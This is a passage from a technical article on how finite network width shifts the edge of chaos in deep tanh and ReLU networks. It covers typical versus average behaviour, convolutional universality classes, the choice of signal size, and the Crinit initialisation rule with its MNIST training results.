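which is 2 for a linear network and 5 for ReLU, so a₁ is −1 and −2.5. For tanh, fluctuations of the signal size add smaller terms, and a₁ is −1.68 on the infinite-width edge at σ_b² = 0.05. At that point, a network of width 64 shrinks the typical squared distance 14-fold over 100 layers.

Networks also differ more from one another as they get deeper. For the same tanh network, the variance of the logarithm of the squared distance grows by about 4/N per layer. When the depth equals the width, the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 2, so squared distances seven times larger or smaller than the typical value are common. The ratio of depth to width also controls the fluctuations of the neural tangent kernel.

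Gradients follow the same walk in the backward pass, so the median squared gradient shrinks in a network of width 64 on the infinite-width edge. The mean over networks grows slightly, reaching 1.6 times its output value 96 layers below the output, but gradients in a single network will probably shrink. Caesar also measured the gradients of a cross-entropy loss on MNIST images, and they drifted at the same rate within the measurement error.

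A single network processes many pairs of inputs, so Caesar sent 200 pairs through each of 1,000 networks with 200 layers. The distance between the two inputs shrank in 93% of pairs. About 40% of the variance in the logarithm of that distance was common to all the pairs in a network, so some randomly drawn networks are more ordered than others with identical settings.

### Does the edge move?

Researchers have disagreed about whether finite width moves the edge. *Opening the Black Box* (2024) notes that experiments on real networks differ from the infinite-width predictions for the critical point and the depth scale. Calculations did not show such a shift.

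Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, used methods from quantum field theory for adding weak interactions to a solvable model. They expanded in the ratio of depth to width, which they assumed to be small. To first order, the correction changed the depth scale but not the critical point. They advised scepticism about this result because the expansion breaks down at the critical point.

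Simulations in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2025) suggested the opposite. The paper measured the Lyapunov exponent of tanh networks with σ_b = 0.3. This exponent is the average change per layer in the logarithm of a tiny distance between two activation vectors, and a positive value means chaos. In the narrowest networks it was negative at every weight variance tested, so these networks had no chaotic phase in that range. In wider networks it crossed zero at a weight variance that approached the infinite-width prediction as the width grew.

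*Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026) studies networks of leaky ReLU neurons without biases, following the length of one signal instead of the distance between two. It proves that the logarithm of this length changes by a fixed average amount λ per layer, with Gaussian fluctuations proportional to the square root of the depth. He initialisation keeps the average squared length constant, but its λ is negative at low widths and approaches zero as the width grows. With He initialisation and a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs, a typical signal's length after 100 layers is about 0.9 of its original value at width 1,024, 0.14 at width 64 and 7 × 10⁻⁹ at width 8. The paper's formula for λ agrees with half of Caesar's drift, the factor of one half arising because λ describes length rather than squared length.

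Kogler and colleagues propose Lyapunov initialisation, which makes the weights just large enough that λ = 0. They trained leaky ReLU networks with 100 layers of 10 neurons on MNIST, using 100 random seeds per method. Their methods clearly outperformed He and standard orthogonal initialisation. Most networks either failed to train or reached good accuracy, so the new methods mainly made success more likely. They also tried drawing several random networks and keeping the one whose output size was closest to 1, which helped in the first few epochs but not later.

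In any bias-free ReLU network, larger weights do not stop inputs from becoming alike. That may be why correcting the weight variance to preserve the typical signal size matters less in wider networks. In Caesar's runs with 96 layers of 64 ReLU neurons, the corrected variance gave 48.0% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 49.1% for He initialisation. At width 10, the signal would vanish almost completely without the correction, so there is much more for it to repair.

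### How far the edge moves

For a practitioner, the useful edge is the one on which the typical distance stays the same. The drift is zero there, so ln χ₁ has to equal −a₁/N, which is positive. Caesar converts this into a change of weight variance at a fixed bias variance:

Δσ_w² ≈ −a₁ / (N s)

Here s is the rate at which ln χ₁ rises with σ_w². For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, s is about 0.21 and the edge shifts by 7.9/N, from σ_w² = 1.76 to about 1.88 at width 64 but only to 1.77 at width 784.

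The rate s is small because larger weights also increase the signal size, which pushes neurons onto the flat ends of tanh and offsets much of the extra stretching. At the zero-bias end of the edge, s falls to zero and the formula fails. The shift there is of order 1/√N. A tanh network without biases reaches its typical edge at σ_w² = 1.31 for width 64 and 1.13 for width 256, compared with 1 at infinite width.

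To check the formula, Caesar simulated pairs of inputs without drawing any weight matrices. When one layer's values are fixed and the weights are Gaussian, the two pre-activations at each neuron of the next layer are jointly Gaussian, and three averages over the current layer determine their variances and covariance. The simulation is therefore exact at any width. The measured drift was within 2% of the theory at widths 64 and 256. The measured shift agreed with the formula at widths of 256 and above, but at width 64 it was 0.14 instead of the predicted 0.12. At width 16 the drift formula failed for small signals, because their size takes too many layers to settle.

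Orthogonal weights can test the mechanism because they preserve lengths, so only the activation function can make distances fluctuate. The infinite-width edge stays where it is, but a₁ for tanh at σ_b² = 0.05 should shrink in magnitude from −1.68 to −0.51. The measured shift was indeed about a quarter of the shift with Gaussian weights, but it was also 13–18% smaller than the orthogonal theory predicts. Caesar could not explain this gap.

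### Why the calculations and simulations disagreed

Calculations such as Grosvenor and Jefferson's describe averages over many networks, while simulations that follow single networks show typical behaviour. On the infinite-width edge, the average squared distance grows slightly with depth, but the typical squared distance shrinks. The critical point for the average is therefore at smaller weights than the infinite-width edge, and the critical point for typical behaviour is at larger weights.

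The order of the expansion matters too. Shifting the edge by an amount proportional to 1/N multiplies a quantity by a factor such as exp(kL/N), where k is a constant. To first order this is 1 + kL/N, which looks like a small correction at an unchanged critical point. The shift becomes visible only when the depth L is comparable to the width N, where a first-order expansion is no longer reliable. Caesar concludes that the results do not contradict each other.

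This explanation does not account for an earlier measurement, cited by Grosvenor and Jefferson, that seemed to put the edge at width 784 near σ_w² = 1.55 for σ_b² = 0.05, well below the predicted 1.76. At that width, the typical edge should lie about 0.01 above the prediction. The edge for the average lies below the prediction, but only by about 0.002 according to Caesar's estimate of the average growth rate. Some other effect must account for most of the measured difference.

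### Convolutional networks change phase differently

Tamai and colleagues also asked what kind of transition occurs at the edge. Once two signals in a network are identical, they stay identical in every later layer. Physicists call this an absorbing state, meaning one that a system can enter but not leave. Transitions into absorbing states fall into classes, and those in the same class follow the same power laws.

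Wide fully connected networks belong to the simplest universality class, mean-field. Just inside the chaotic phase, 1 − c* is proportional to the distance from the edge, and the depth scale is inversely proportional to it. For finite widths, Tamai and colleagues proposed that 1 − c, averaged over networks on the edge, shrinks by an extra (μ/N)(1 − c) at each layer. They fitted μ ≈ 0.66 for tanh at σ_b = 0.3 and left open how to calculate it. Caesar's a₁ is a different number, since it describes the typical distance between two very similar inputs, not an average over networks.

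In simulated convolutional networks with only five or ten channels, the transition followed the laws of directed percolation, a model of something that spreads between neighbours and can die out, such as an infection. This is because a difference between two signals can pass only between nearby positions. Near the edge, 1 − c* then grows as the distance from it to the power 0.28 for one-dimensional inputs and 0.58 for two-dimensional ones, so the chaotic phase sets in more abruptly. Tamai and colleagues suggest comparing the depth with the image's side length raised to a power, about 1.8 in two dimensions, rather than with the width.

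The simulated transitions were at σ_w² ≈ 1.98 in one dimension and 1.97 in two, slightly above the infinite-width value of 1.95. Caesar's formula gives a shift in the same direction, but it does not cover convolutions. Practical convolutional networks often have hundreds of channels, so they may follow the mean-field laws to considerable depth.

### Which point on the edge?

In the infinite-width theory, every point on a tanh network's edge of chaos preserves small distances equally well, but the points differ in q*, the size at which the signal settles. When q* is small, neurons stay on the nearly straight middle part of tanh, so the network can represent only nearly linear functions. A larger q* makes the network more nonlinear, but it also erases differences between inputs in fewer layers.

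The constant β measures this loss, since 1 − c approaches β/l on the edge whatever its starting value. Tamai and colleagues point out that training therefore depends on the ratio L/β. If the ratio is very small, the neural tangent kernel is nearly constant for similar inputs and training is slow. If it is very large, the kernel has the same entry for every pair of different inputs, and the network cannot use similarities between inputs to classify new ones. The trade-off between training speed and generalisation therefore also exists along the edge.

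The ten-image example shows this for two erf networks with 20 layers, both exactly on the edge:

| | q* = 1 | q* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 2.5 | 16 |
| Condition number κ | 9.3 | 20 |
| Average prediction for the new image | 0.47 | 0.74 |

The network with the smaller signal takes about twice as many steps to train but predicts the new image much better. In the fixed-kernel theory, reducing q* further would keep improving the prediction towards its one-layer value of 0.83, but that theory doesn't account for the disadvantages of starting from a nearly linear network.

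Caesar estimated how much a larger q* reduces the precision with which the similarity of two inputs can be recovered from the last layer. The experiment sent 128 pairs of inputs, with values of 1 − c from 0.001 to 1, through random tanh networks of widths 64 to 512. With 40 layers, the precision did not depend on q* up to about 0.1 to 0.3 and was the same as in a linear network, so small signals do not get lost in the random fluctuations. The precision fell once L/β exceeded about 2, when the range of similarities had narrowed by a factor of about e.

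For nearly linear signals, precision depended only on the ratio of width to depth, N/L, so width must grow in proportion to depth to keep the same precision. The edge of chaos for ReLU is a single point, so q* cannot be reduced to slow the loss of precision. ReLU networks transmitted between 1.3 and 4.6 times fewer bits than the nearly linear tanh networks.

Caesar's rule is to take the largest q* for which L/β is about 2. For tanh this gives q* = 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96. At large depth q* falls as L^(−1/2), because β ≈ 1/(2q*²) for small signals. The threshold of 2 comes from the measurement and trial training runs, not from a derivation. In those runs, which used two random seeds per setting, accuracy was usually best when the range of similarities narrowed by a factor between e^0.5 and e.

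### Saturation sets a looser limit

Bukva and colleagues proposed a limit on the edge that does not depend on depth, at σ_w² ≈ 2, where saturation begins. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, their 100-layer networks of width 1,024 lost accuracy at large weight variances much more gradually than their MNIST networks had. In a brief test, networks with Swish, which does not flatten large positive values, lost no accuracy along their own edge.

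One experiment used networks with a single hidden layer of eight neurons to isolate saturation from the effects of depth. Accuracy on MNIST stayed flat up to a threshold weight variance, then fell roughly linearly as the variance increased. The threshold fell as the bias variance rose, as expected, but it was about twice the predicted value.

Caesar's rule would exclude most of the range in which Bukva and colleagues' deep networks trained well. At σ_w² = 1.95, near the predicted onset of saturation, Tamai and colleagues' formula gives β ≈ 4.3, so L/β is 23 for a 100-layer network, more than ten times Caesar's compression limit. Bukva and colleagues trained networks of width 784 for 30 to 100 epochs, whereas Caesar trained networks of width 64 for two epochs. The limit is therefore better read as a guide to fast training of narrow networks than as a bound on what can train.

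Caesar's rule fits the results for Ghavasieh and colleagues' 300-layer networks, which failed to train on MNIST once the bias variance on the edge reached about 0.006. The signal size at that point is about 0.2, and the rule requires less than 0.1 at that depth.

### Training from the computed starting point

Caesar combined the choice of q* with the finite-width shift in an initialisation rule called Crinit. Given the activation function, depth and width, it works as follows for tanh:

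1. Choose q* so that L/β is about 2.
2. Set σ_w² = exp(−a₁/N)/E[φ′(√q* Z)²], which is the infinite-width value with the correction for width.
3. Set σ_b² to whatever value makes q* the settled signal size. If that would be negative, use the zero-bias point of the finite-width edge.
4. Scale the first layer's weights so that the first hidden layer already has signal size q*.

For leaky ReLU, the rule sets the slope for negative inputs according to the depth, as in tailored rectifiers, and then applies the width correction.

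The main test used fully connected networks of width 64 on MNIST, without skip connections or normalisation. For each initialisation rule and depth, the learning rate was picked from three options in a pilot run, and a hundred new networks were then trained for two epochs. LeCun's rule is σ_w² = 1 without biases. The rows marked "infinite-width edge" use Crinit's q* and first layer but omit the width correction.

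| Starting point | Accuracy, 32 layers | Steps to 85% training accuracy, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, LeCun | 94.4% | 257 | 71.3% |
| Tanh, infinite-width edge | 95.1% | 164 | 89.3% |
| Tanh, Crinit | 95.2% | 159 | 90.3% |
| Orthogonal tanh, σ_w² = 1 | 95.4% | 168 | 94.3% |
| Orthogonal tanh, infinite-width edge | 95.8% | 96 | 95.5% |
| Orthogonal tanh, Crinit | 95.8% | 95 | 95.5% |
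| ReLU, He | 91.0% | 573 | 49.1% |
| Leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0% | 211 | 92.5% |

(The last figure leaves out 21 networks that diverged. At a third of the learning rate none diverged, and accuracy was 91.1%.)

At 96 layers, Crinit gains 19 percentage points over LeCun's rule. The width correction accounts for only 0.9 of those points, less than its standard error of 1.2. In a larger comparison at 32 layers, 1,000 networks with the correction and 1,000 without it reached the same accuracy, though the corrected networks needed 4% fewer steps. Orthogonal weights made a much larger difference at 96 layers than the correction did.

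At width 32 and depth 96, neither version trained well with Gaussian weights, reaching 66.0% with the correction and 68.4% without it. Even at the zero-bias end of the finite-width edge, q* is 0.31, which suits a network of 32 layers but is too large for 96. The infinite-width point has a suitable q*, but the typical squared distance shrinks about 36-fold over the 96 layers. Crinit's leaky ReLU avoids this conflict because it needs no particular signal size, and the 78 networks that did not diverge reached 89.4%.

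### What the first layer contributes

Part of the gain comes from how the first layer learns and has little to do with the phases. Crinit draws smaller weights for this layer than the standard rules, which use the same scale as for other layers. In stochastic gradient descent, step size does not depend directly on weight size, so smaller weights change faster relative to their size. With Crinit, the first layer's relative step is 2.2 times the standard one in a 32-layer network and 2.8 times in a 96-layer network.

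Caesar tested this on Fashion-MNIST, tuning the learning rate for every version. Shrinking the input instead of the first-layer weights gives the same function at initialisation, but the network trains differently. With 96 layers and two epochs of training, accuracy was 77.3% with the smaller input, 79.8% with smaller first-layer weights and 75.4% with a first layer of the standard size. The signal at initialisation therefore cannot explain the difference between the first two.

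The same experiments compared Crinit with standard rules whose weight scale was also tuned. In twelve comparisons covering three kinds of network, two depths and two training lengths, Crinit was more accurate in eight and statistically tied in four. When Crinit used a standard first layer, it was more accurate in only two, tied in nine and less accurate in one. When the tuned tanh rule used Crinit's first layer, it did as well as Crinit. Crinit's main practical advantage over a search is therefore that it computes a good starting point directly.

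For tanh without biases, the search chose weight variances of 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of the finite-width edge at 1.31. Caesar takes this as a sign that the search finds the edge. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the two values are neighbours on a coarse grid, and a larger weight variance also raises q*, which could improve training for a separate reason.

All of these runs used small image datasets, fully connected networks of width 32 or 64, and two depths. The theory does not cover skip connections or normalisation, both of which change how distances grow. At widths of several hundred or more, the shift at σ_b² = 0.05 is only about 0.01 in weight variance, so it is unlikely to matter much unless the network is also extremely deep. The experiments do not test the trade-off between trainability and generalisation. They compare starting points by test accuracy and training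 speed after short training, and include no networks far into the chaotic phase trained with learning rates small enough to memorise the training data.
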